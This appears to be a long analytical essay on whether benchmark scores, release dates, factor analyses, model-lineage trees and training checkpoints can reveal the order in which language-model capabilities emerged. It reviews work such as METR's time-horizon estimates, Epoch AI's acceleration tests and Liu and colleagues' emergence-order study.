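| 100% (no noise) | 77% |
| 76% (as for the most stable coding model) | 60% |
| 44% (as for the least stable) | 36% |
| 38% | 32%, the observed value |

Noise could therefore account for 17 to 41 points of the 45-point gap between 77% and 32%. The range is wide because nobody has published the overlap between two runs of Opus 4.6 on KWBench. I expect KWBench to be fairly noisy, because an answer must meet all five criteria to pass. An answer with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would pass only 59% of the time.

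There is some evidence that the two models specialise. The tasks that only GPT-5.4 passed include six leadership dilemmas and four decisions about entering a market. Those that only Opus 4.6 passed include five operations tasks with patterns hidden in the data and four about advisers whose interests differ from their client's. Random variation would tend to spread across subjects, but these groups are small, and with so many categories some clustering would appear by chance. Running both models several more times and publishing every result would be a much better test.

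### How many dimensions the scores need

For larger collections of models, researchers usually use factor analysis. It treats each score as a sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors, multiplied by weights, called loadings, plus an error specific to that test. Tests that load on the same factor tend to separate the same models, so if the models differ along one dimension, one factor should be enough.

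*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The models were mostly from the GPT-3 period, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation: comprehension (33%), language modelling (predicting ordinary text, 31%) and reasoning (17%). The fit was poor, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models. It scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.90.

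Across the study's 29 models, those with instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). This suggests that development forks when developers turn a base model into an assistant. The assistant gains one ability and loses some of another, so neither model is a later stage of the other. The correlation doesn't prove that tuning caused the change, but an effect in this direction is plausible, since tuning rewards a model for giving good answers rather than for imitating ordinary text.

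A much larger analysis shows how the number of important factors can depend on the shape of the curve. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used scores from 4,395 models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. Kearns compared the factors in the real scores with those in random tables of the same size and kept the five that were stronger than chance.

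When the relation between factors and scores was a straight line, one of the five factors accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. It was moderately related to the number of parameters (R² = 0.474), and Kearns suspected that this apparent general ability was mostly a stand-in for model size. In a new version, the structured capabilities model, size influences the factors, and the relation between factors and scores is an S-shaped curve. The large factor disappeared in this version, and the three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variation.

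Kearns concludes that including size shows the general factor to be illusory, but the comparison doesn't establish this. When Kearns kept the S-shaped curve but left size out, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before, so the curve alone is enough to break up the large factor. The structured model predicted unseen groups of questions somewhat better than principal components did, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

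Finding several factors doesn't necessarily mean that development followed several paths. In Kearns's structured model, the first factor loads on simple tasks such as counting objects and rises among fairly small models. The third loads on tasks such as tracking objects as they are shuffled and appears mostly in the largest models. This pattern looks more like successive stages on one path than separate branches.

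Even a perfectly nested order can produce this result. Suppose one model solves nothing, a second solves only an easy task, a third also solves a medium one, and a fourth also solves a hard one. The correlation is 0.58 between the easy and medium tasks but only 0.33 between the easy and hard tasks, because the easy task separates only the weakest model from the rest and the hard task only the strongest. With more tasks at each level, an ordinary factor analysis can put easy and hard tasks on different factors, even though every model fits the order.

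The number of dimensions also depends on who takes the tests. In 2026, researchers fitted a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. They included human test-takers, most of whom do very well on abstract puzzles and badly on graduate science questions. Many models do the opposite, so one scale can't fit both groups. This difference between people and models would require another axis even if all the models followed one path.

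That analysis also needed strong assumptions, because only 6% of its table had scores. Without these assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting procedure produced different sets of axes. The researchers got the runs to agree by assuming an order among the human groups and by nudging each release in a model family above the one before it. This is reasonable for filling gaps, but it assumes part of the history, so the result isn't independent evidence that each family improved steadily on every axis.

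### Why one large factor is compatible with branching

The reverse mistake is to treat one large factor as proof of a single path. Suppose that two developers each release four models, with these scores on coding and on images:

| Release | Developer 1: coding | Developer 1: images | Developer 2: coding | Developer 2: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Second | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
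| Third | 70 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Fourth | 90 | 80 | 80 | 90 |

If a score of 50 counts as having the capability, Developer 1 gets coding one release before images, and Developer 2 gets them in the opposite order. But the first principal component accounts for about 95% of the variation in the eight pairs of scores, because both developers improve a lot at both tasks. The difference in order is entirely in the remaining 5%.

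A large first factor shows that models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. It supports ranking one model as stronger than another when the two are far apart, such as the first and fourth releases. It is poor evidence of which capability came first when two appear close together.

Real models show a similar but less tidy pattern. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software bugs, with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, for 34 frontier models from 10 laboratories. The correlation is 0.72, so the two abilities generally rise together, but a straight line from one score to the other would leave about half of the variation unexplained. The relation also varies between laboratories and over time, and some of the unexplained variation may reflect different priorities.

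The Claude and Gemini models in Ho and colleagues' study show these priorities more directly. They tended to depart from prediction in opposite directions on coding and on GeoBench, an image benchmark that asks where a photograph was taken. Two models at the same place on the scale can reverse their order from one benchmark to the other. Random error should scatter such differences across developers, so a pattern that recurs within one company suggests a small branch. The Claude models are not independent cases, though, which is one reason for caution.

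### Ancestors and cousins

The scores can suggest that development branched, but to find where, researchers need to know which models descend from which. A fine-tuned variant descends directly from its base model, whereas models from different companies may share only training text and published techniques.

Most models in a snapshot are therefore more like cousins than ancestors and descendants. GPT-5.4 ranks below Opus 4.6 on KWBench, but it isn't an early version of Opus 4.6. Biologists make the same point about chimpanzees and humans, which share an ancestor that was neither.

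A model's outputs may reveal its origins when its developers don't disclose them. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method that geneticists use to reconstruct how populations are related. It compares how often two models continue the same text in the same way, much as geneticists compare how common each variant of a gene is in two populations.

In the standard procedure, Yax and colleagues take 128 fragments of mathematical text or computer code and ask each model to continue every fragment 32 times. They compare only the first four characters of each continuation, because models divide text into tokens differently. The similarity between two models is:

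S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

P₁ and P₂ are the proportions of times the two models gave a particular continuation, and the sums run over all continuations of all fragments. S is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the models never give the same continuation. The distance between the models is −log S.

Suppose there is only one fragment. One model continues it with "then" three quarters of the time and "with" one quarter of the time, while another uses each word half the time. The top of the formula is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the bottom is √(0.625 × 0.5), or about 0.56. The similarity is therefore about 0.89 and the distance about 0.11. A standard algorithm called neighbour joining uses the distances between every pair of models to build a tree in which close models sit on nearby branches.

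Yax and colleagues tested the method on descendants of Mistral 7B whose developers had disclosed the models' origins. It recovered the correct tree from the outputs of five of these models. They then applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear groups, and models of the same version and size tended to cluster within the Llama group.

Closeness in the tree doesn't always mean descent, though. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were mixed together, although they come from different developers. Each was trained on some version of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The tree therefore reflects shared training data as well as shared parameters. Closed models are harder to place because most are available only through chat services that add text to the prompt, so they don't continue exactly the same fragments.

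The trees also don't reliably show the order in which models appeared. Neighbour joining produces an unrooted tree, which shows which models are close but not which came first. When Yax and colleagues repeated the Mistral test with computer code, the branches were right but the algorithm put the root in the wrong place. Neighbour joining also puts every model at the tip of a branch, even when one model in the sample is the ancestor of others. The sample included Mistral 7B and two of its descendants, OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha, but without release dates or developers' documentation, the tree can't show that one of the three is the parent.

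Surviving ancestors are useful for studying capabilities because researchers can test them too. Suppose Q and R in the first table come from the same base model. If the base model solves A and B but neither C nor D, the two variants probably gained different abilities on separate branches. If it solves all four, each variant lost one ability. Q and R have the same scores in both cases, so their scores alone can't show which happened.

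### Counting related models

Related models share strengths and weaknesses, so they are not independent observations. This affects the test for a nested order as well as correlations. Suppose people release three fine-tuned copies of Q, all with the same results as Q. The first table now has seven models and 35 cells but still only one error, so its coefficient of reproducibility rises from 0.95 to 0.97. Five models now solve C and only two solve D, which makes C look easier and therefore earlier. These changes occur only because people chose to build on Q, so they give us no new evidence about C or D.

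Shared base models can also create a correlation from almost no evidence. If ten variants of one base model can both write code and translate, and ten variants of another can do neither, the two abilities are perfectly correlated across the 20 models. But that correlation may come from a single difference between the two base models. A shared base model is also a common cause that can link two abilities when neither needs the other.

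Large samples may therefore contain less information than their size suggests. The leaderboard Kearns used had 4,576 entries but only 64 distinct architectures, and Kearns excluded entries only when results were missing. Of the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues analysed, 17 came from OpenAI or Cohere. By contrast, Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models from an earlier version of the leaderboard, reducing their sample from 3,862 to 591. They still found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation, so near-duplicates probably don't fully explain large general factors.

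When removing models would waste too much data, a rough correction is to estimate how many independent models the sample is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the average number per family, and ρ is how similar models in the same family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The sample in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* has 34 models from 10 laboratories, or 3.4 per laboratory. Treating each laboratory as a family gives these approximate ranges for its correlation of 0.72:

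| Similarity within a laboratory (ρ) | Effective number of models | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| 0.5 | about 15 | 0.34 to 0.90 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.17 to 0.93 |

The true similarity is unknown, and the formula is exact only in simpler cases. Coding and science scores probably rise together even under the most severe correction, but the strength of the relation becomes very uncertain.

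Yax and colleagues used a stricter check when they tested whether the distances between models could predict benchmark scores. A predictor fitted to data that included a model's siblings could do well just by giving the model a score like theirs. To prevent this, they left out one whole family at a time, fitted the predictor to the others and tested it on the missing family. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was still 0.68, so the distances carry some information about capability beyond family membership.

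The same principle applies to the order in which capabilities appear. Researchers could arrange each family's releases by date, note whether C or D came first, and then count families instead of models. If C came first in nine of ten unrelated families, that would be good evidence for a common order. If the families split five to five, they would have no common order, even if one family included a hundred variants that all solved C.

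## Turning a ranking into a dated history of releases

Developers announce models on public dates that don't depend on any benchmark, so researchers can use the dates to test a ranking as well as to turn it into a history. If the ranking reflects progress over time, later models should tend to rank higher. The test is fair only if the dates weren't used to build the scale, and Ho and colleagues didn't use them to build theirs.

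### The trend on the capability scale

For their main trend, Ho and colleagues used only models released from 2023 onwards, because earlier data are sparse. They fitted a straight line to the capabilities of frontier models, meaning those that were the strongest known when they were released. The line rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), a little over half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The choice of benchmarks hardly affects the rate. When they dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the scale 100 times, the median rate was 0.54. The starting year matters more, as including models from before 2023 lowers the rate to 0.42.

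Their formula for time horizons turns this rate into a doubling time. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year, so it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln 7.6 = 4.1 months. The paper's main text gives about 5 months and a footnote gives 4. The footnote is right, since 5 months fits only the bottom of the interval, 0.45 units a year. The top gives 3.4 months. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months over the whole period since 2019, but noted that the trend may have sped up in 2024.

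The formula fits the measured horizons well (R² = 0.85), but some of that agreement is expected because any two quantities that rise over the same years are correlated. Comparing models of similar age is a harder test. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 came out five weeks apart, and the formula predicts horizons of 108 minutes for o3 and 43 for Opus 4. METR, where Kwa and colleagues did their work, re-estimated the horizons on a larger set of tasks as 121 and 101 minutes (METR, 2026). The formula ranks the two models correctly but greatly overestimates the gap between them. METR's tasks are mostly software work, at which Claude models tend to do better than their overall rank suggests.

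### Counting models out of order

Ho and colleagues list the capabilities of 17 notable models. The table below orders these models by release date and shows how many earlier models score higher than each one.

| Released | Model | Capability | Earlier models that score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Jul 2023 | Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Mar 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 0 |
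| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 1.77 | 0 |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 0 |
| Jul 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 1.66 | 3 |
| Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 2.16 | 0 |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 1.97 | 1 |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | 2.28 | 0 |
| Jan 2025 | o3-mini | 2.29 | 0 |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 2 |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 4 |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | 2.51 | 0 |
| Apr 2025 | o4-mini | 2.47 | 0 |
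| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 4 |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | 2.51 | 0 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0 |

Seventeen models make 136 pairs. Two of these are ties, because o3 and Grok 4 have the same capability score and o3 and o4-mini came out on the same day. Of the other 134 pairs, 15 (11%) are inversions, in which the later model scores lower. Shuffling the dates at random would produce 67 inversions on average. If the GPT-4o in the ranking is the updated version that OpenAI released in November 2024, there are 17 inversions instead of 15.

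All 15 inversions are between models released less than six months apart. They make up about a quarter of the 57 untied pairs that close together, and the 77 pairs further apart are all in the right order. In this sample, the ranking reliably shows which of two models is older when their release dates differ by half a year or more, but it is much less reliable for closer dates. In six of the inversions, the scores also differ by less than 0.1 units, which is too little to mean much. Claude Opus 4, for example, is only 0.02 below o1 and 0.03 below o3-mini.

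Other inversions have clearer causes. OpenAI built GPT-4o-mini to be small and cheap, not to beat the strongest models of the previous spring. GPT-4.5 was large and expensive, but it came out after OpenAI had begun releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4.5 doesn't do this, and it scores below the reasoning models o1-mini, o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

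A sample with more small models would contain many more inversions. Suppose a developer had released a small model in September 2025 with a capability of 1.70. Thirteen of the 17 models in the table would be both older and stronger, so this release would raise the number of inversions from 15 to 28. Some of the new inversions would span more than a year, since the model would rank below GPT-4o from May 2024. Developers often release several sizes of a model on the same day, so one date can appear at several places in the ranking. The rate of inversions in the table is low partly because the models were chosen for being notable, and most were their developers' best at the time.

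### Why a low rank does not mean an early date

A high rank rules out an early release date, at least for public models. No model in the table had reached 2.65 before August 2025, so another model at that level is probably no older than GPT-5. But a low-ranked model could be old or new, because developers keep releasing models weaker than their best. Dating the imaginary small model by its capability would place it in the spring of 2024, well over a year too early.

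Cheaper training methods make such models common. Ho and colleagues estimate how fast the methods improve with this equation:

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and k determines how much capability rises with extra compute. The number b represents everything that raises capability at a given amount of compute, and Ho and colleagues treat a rise in b as algorithmic progress.

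Compute and methods have improved together, so fitting both to all models at once makes it hard to tell their effects apart. Ho and colleagues first estimated k within three families from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). The models in a family share a training recipe and differ in compute, so b should be about the same for all of them. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units. Ho and colleagues then used this k to calculate b for other models and found that b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier.

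A year of better methods therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. After two years, a developer could match an earlier model with about 1/34 of its compute. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. About 0.30 of that would have come from methods and 0.25 from compute, which would have had to grow about 4.5-fold each year.

This calculation depends heavily on k. LLaMA 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and an annual saving of 4 times. LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12 and a saving of 20 times, and Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 differs so much. Across the three families, estimates of the annual saving range from 1 (no saving) to 50 times. When they estimated k from all models with known compute, they got a k of 0.22 and a saving of 2.7 times. They expect this last estimate to understate progress because some of the benefit of better methods is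 attributed to compute.

The method also assumes that the value of k measured on Meta's models applies to every developer's models, and that new methods help small and large training runs equally. If some inventions help only at large scale, k itself would change over time. And b reflects the whole training recipe, including the data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms alone.

Comparing single models can give absurd estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. In fact, the two developers had used different amounts of compute at about the same time.

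Distillation also makes rank and date diverge. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains abilities that its own training compute wouldn't have produced. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because the small model's F doesn't include the compute used to train the large one. Including them changed the estimate only slightly (a factor of about 5 a year instead of 6), although developers often don't disclose which models they distilled.

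A new specialised model may rank low on a general scale even if it sets a record in its speciality, so its rank may not match its release date. Ho and colleagues mostly avoided such models, but a snapshot of every available model will include them.

### From dated models to dated capabilities

Dating the models is only a step towards a release history, which is about when capabilities first appeared. The usual approach is to set a passing score on each benchmark and find the first release that reaches it. The order can depend on the passing score. Take two invented benchmarks, one with difficulty 1.80 and slope 1, the other with difficulty 1.90 and slope 4:

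| Passing score | Difficulty 1.80, slope 1 | Difficulty 1.90, slope 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | o1-mini, September 2024 |
| 80% | needs a capability of 3.19, which no model in the table has | o1, December 2024 |

With a passing score of 50%, the benchmark with the gentler slope comes first, but with a passing score of 80%, the other one does. Both orders are valid, so a claim that one capability appeared before another is incomplete without the passing score.

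Dates also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but those for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons in both fields double every seven months, computer use is three to four years behind software, and if they double every four months, it is about two years behind.

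The difference between performance on a test and in ordinary work can be large even within one field. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's larger suite, which means it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person three and a half hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents succeed on the company's own research tasks. For tasks of two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, so it was still just under half 14 months after GPT-5's release.

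Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that METR's curve, and extrapolations of it from capability scores, greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as self-contained, automatically scored and much "cleaner" than real labour, and METR doesn't claim that they represent all work. The curve shows when AI systems succeeded at tasks of that kind, so a reader who takes it as a history of AI in the workplace will date most events too early.

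### How the dated record gets distorted

Researchers often plot only the models that set a record on release, as Ho and colleagues did for their trend line. This guarantees that the ranking and the dates agree, because it leaves out any model that ranks below an earlier one. Nine of the 17 models in the table set a record within that group, and all 36 pairs among them are in order. A series of 17 random numbers would contain about 3.4 record-setters on average, also in perfect order, so the number of record-setters here is evidence of progress but their order is not. Selecting record-setters also favours models that the data overestimate, since those are more likely to set a record.

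Retired models may be unavailable for retesting when a test suite changes. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some had been far from the frontier, and the earliest would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. To keep a curve that starts in 2019, METR joined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones. The joined curve has the same doubling time as before, 196 days, but its early and late parts come from different tests.

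The models that METR did retest show what a change of tasks can do:

| Model | Horizon on the old suite (minutes) | Horizon on the new suite (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The order of these seven models is the same in both columns, but the ratio between the longest and shortest horizons grew from 54 to 91, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new doubling-time estimate is within the old range of uncertainty (129 to 211 days), but the old estimate is just outside the new range (107 to 161 days). The revision shows that the estimated pace is less robust than the order, though it doesn't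 settle whether the old curve was wrong.

New tools can shift old results too. METR changed its testing software at the same time and ran five models on the old tasks with both versions. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model, rose from 122 to 164. The ratio between them doubled, from 13 to 27, though neither model had changed. Much of this was probably noise, since only GPT-4o's scores changed by a statistically significant amount, and three models that METR ran on the new tasks had almost the same horizons with either version. Still, old models may do worse with tools that suit new ones, which makes progress look too fast. An old model may also do better with tools that nobody had when it came out, in which case the curve overstates what was possible at its release date.

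Leaked test questions bias the ranking toward newer models. Once a benchmark is public, its questions may end up in the training data of later models, while models trained before it existed cannot have seen them. GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, dates from November 2023, eight months after GPT-4 and nearly two years before GPT-5, so any leak would favour GPT-5. This bias makes the ranking agree better with the release dates, so a low count of inversions doesn't rule it out. Comparing the models on questions written after all of them were trained would be a good check.

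*How to game the METR plot* (2025 data) points out that METR's suite had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the frontier was in 2025, and that their topics were public. It warns that a laboratory could raise its measured horizon, perhaps inadvertently, by training on those topics, even without copying any questions.

By 2026 the suite was also becoming too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, that point lies beyond the data, and small changes to the curve move it a long way. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon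 of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

For the next six months, the series could show that a model was beyond about 16 hours, but not which of two such models was ahead. In November, METR published results from a harder set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

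### Whether the pace has changed

A dated ranking can also show whether progress has sped up, though this requires better data than ranking models does. In the table, the best capability rose by 0.21 units in the 15 months from GPT-4 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 0.84 in the next 14 months, to GPT-5. The apparent fourfold acceleration depends on starting with GPT-4, which no other model in the table overtook for a year.

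Ho and colleagues used more models and looked for the date at which two straight lines fit the frontier best. They found a break in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as fast. Their formula converts these rates to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months, close to the change from seven months to four that Kwa and colleagues suspected. However, the method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none, so a detection is a reason to investigate but not proof.

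Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stronger test. It covers four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and used them to predict later scores, then repeated this with more of the record included in the fit. It compared the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the fitted data ended.

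Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI got the same broad result when it replaced record-setting models with the main numbered releases of three companies, and when it adjusted for how often models came out, since frequent releases can look like faster progress. The cause of the change in trend is less certain than the change itself, because developers began several related practices within a few months, including more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) and more computation per answer.

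A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. A separate analysis, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, found that one curve, with a doubling time of about five months, fits the results from June 2023 to February 2026 remarkably well. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers have not focused their training on WeirdML's restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

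Ability profiles from Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe method also seem to show steady progress. Researchers took the profiles of 21 language models on all 18 dimensions, combined the dimensions into ten groups and plotted the best score in each group against release dates. Nearly every group followed a straight line, except possibly attention and scanning. One dimension, volume, rises by one level each time the human working time for a question grows about tenfold. A straight line on this dimension means the time grows exponentially, as METR's horizons do, but at a steady rate.

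These results can differ from Epoch AI's without either being wrong. The three measures that showed a speed-up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answers. ADeLe covers a much wider range of abilities, but only through written questions that models answer without tools. If the speed-up came mainly from models learning to write code, run it and correct it, ADeLe would miss much of it.

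The scales also space the models differently. Progress that is steady on one scale can accelerate on another, even if both rank the models in the same order, as with capability units and minutes of time horizon. A trend that is straight on ADeLe's levels may therefore curve on Epoch AI's index.

The ADeLe evidence is also weaker on this question. The researchers fitted only straight lines and judged whether anything else was needed by eye and by the quality of the fit. ADeLe has no questions rated above level 5, so the scores of the strongest models, where a recent acceleration would appear, are extrapolations. Anthropic's Claude models are missing. The speed-up in programming and mathematics seems well supported, but it is unclear whether other abilities sped up too.

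The most recent estimates depend on whether unreleased models count. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the company's own benchmark index, capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the pace has clearly risen but accepts that public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change. METR adds that its figure may overstate the acceleration, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

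## Checking the order against checkpoints saved during training

Release dates show when developers offered a capability, but not when any particular model learned it. Checkpoints do show this, so researchers can use them to test whether a ranking of finished models matches a training history. They put a set of tasks in order twice, once by how many finished models can do each task and once by when a single model learned it, and then compare the two orders. Here are invented results for five tasks:

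| Task | Finished models that pass (of 10) | Training tokens when one model first passes (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a string | 10 | 20 |
| Forming plurals | 8 | 60 |
| Naming capitals | 7 | 40 |
| Translating words | 5 | 150 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 2 | 400 |

The finished models suggest that plurals come before capitals, but the model learned them the other way round. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

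ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's two ranks. Two of the five tasks differ by one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

Even a perfect match with one training run would mean little if other models learned the tasks in a different order. An order inferred from a snapshot of many models can match all their training histories only if those histories agree with one another.

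### The order of 91 simple tasks

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this agreement on models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from four families: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and LLM360. They wrote 91 tasks that they expected even small models to learn eventually. Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, turning a verb into its -ing form or naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composites that chain simple steps together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". An answer counts only if it matches exactly.

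For each model, the researchers tested about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion training tokens. They defined a task's emergence time as the first checkpoint at which accuracy exceeded 80%, then correlated the emergence times of every pair of models. The correlation averaged 0.81 across the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying emerged first, followed by simple operations on letters, picking facts out of a passage and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last.

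The agreement persisted despite differences in training data. LLM360's two models, Amber and Crystal, had a correlation of 0.87, although Amber was trained mainly on ordinary language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code.

Some of the numbers in the paper don't match. Liu and colleagues describe nine models, which would make 36 pairs, but their main table has ten models, including an extra Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The average without it is 0.82, so it barely affects the result. Their additional comparisons use the nine models but include up to 107 tasks, more than the 91 they describe.

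The 45 pairs also provide less evidence than 45 independent pairs would, because they come from only ten models in four families. But the agreement is unlikely to be due to the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Barez and colleagues cite a study of repeated Pythia runs in which the timing of learning was largely consistent when researchers changed the seed.

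### Fixed and relative thresholds

The agreement depends heavily on the definition of emergence. Liu and colleagues also tried relative thresholds, under which a task emerges when a model reaches a certain share of its own best score. They compared four definitions on the nine models:

| A task emerges when accuracy first reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
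| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that agreement falls because a relative threshold requires different levels of skill from strong and weak models. Suppose one model finishes training with 96% on a translation task and another finishes with 20%. A threshold of half the best score is 48% for the first model but only 10% for the second. The second model could reach 10% early by knowing a few easy words, so translation would count as one of its early skills even though it never learned to translate.

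The results for particular pairs of models fit this explanation. The correlation between the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and the OLMo 2 model with 13 billion is 0.72 when the threshold is 50% and 0.09 when the threshold is half of each model's best score. The correlation between the same Pythia model and the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which are much closer in ability, only falls from 0.91 to 0.87 with the same change in threshold.

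However, fixed thresholds may also make the agreement look too high. When a model never learned a task, Liu and colleagues set the emergence time just after the end of training. If two models never learn the same tasks, those tasks tie for last place in both orders, which raises the correlation. Suppose two models never learn the same 40 of 100 tasks and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders. The correlation between their orders would be about 0.77. With 12 unlearned tasks, it would be about 0.32.

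Under a relative threshold, a model passes every task on which it ever scores above zero, so most of these shared last places disappear. This could explain some of the drop from about 0.8 to 0.5, but probably not all of it, since the 50% threshold leaves fewer tasks unlearned than the 80% one and yet gives a higher average correlation. Knowing that models find the same tasks too hard is still useful, but it is evidence about difficulty rather than order. A better test of order would include only the tasks that both models learned.

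The checkpoints are also too far apart to show the order in which a model learns tasks in quick succession. With 91 tasks and about 20 checkpoints, many tasks must share an emergence time. Liu and colleagues give the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. The OLMo 2 models make most of their progress on basic grammar within the first 50 billion tokens, so early skills learned one after another could all appear at the same checkpoint.

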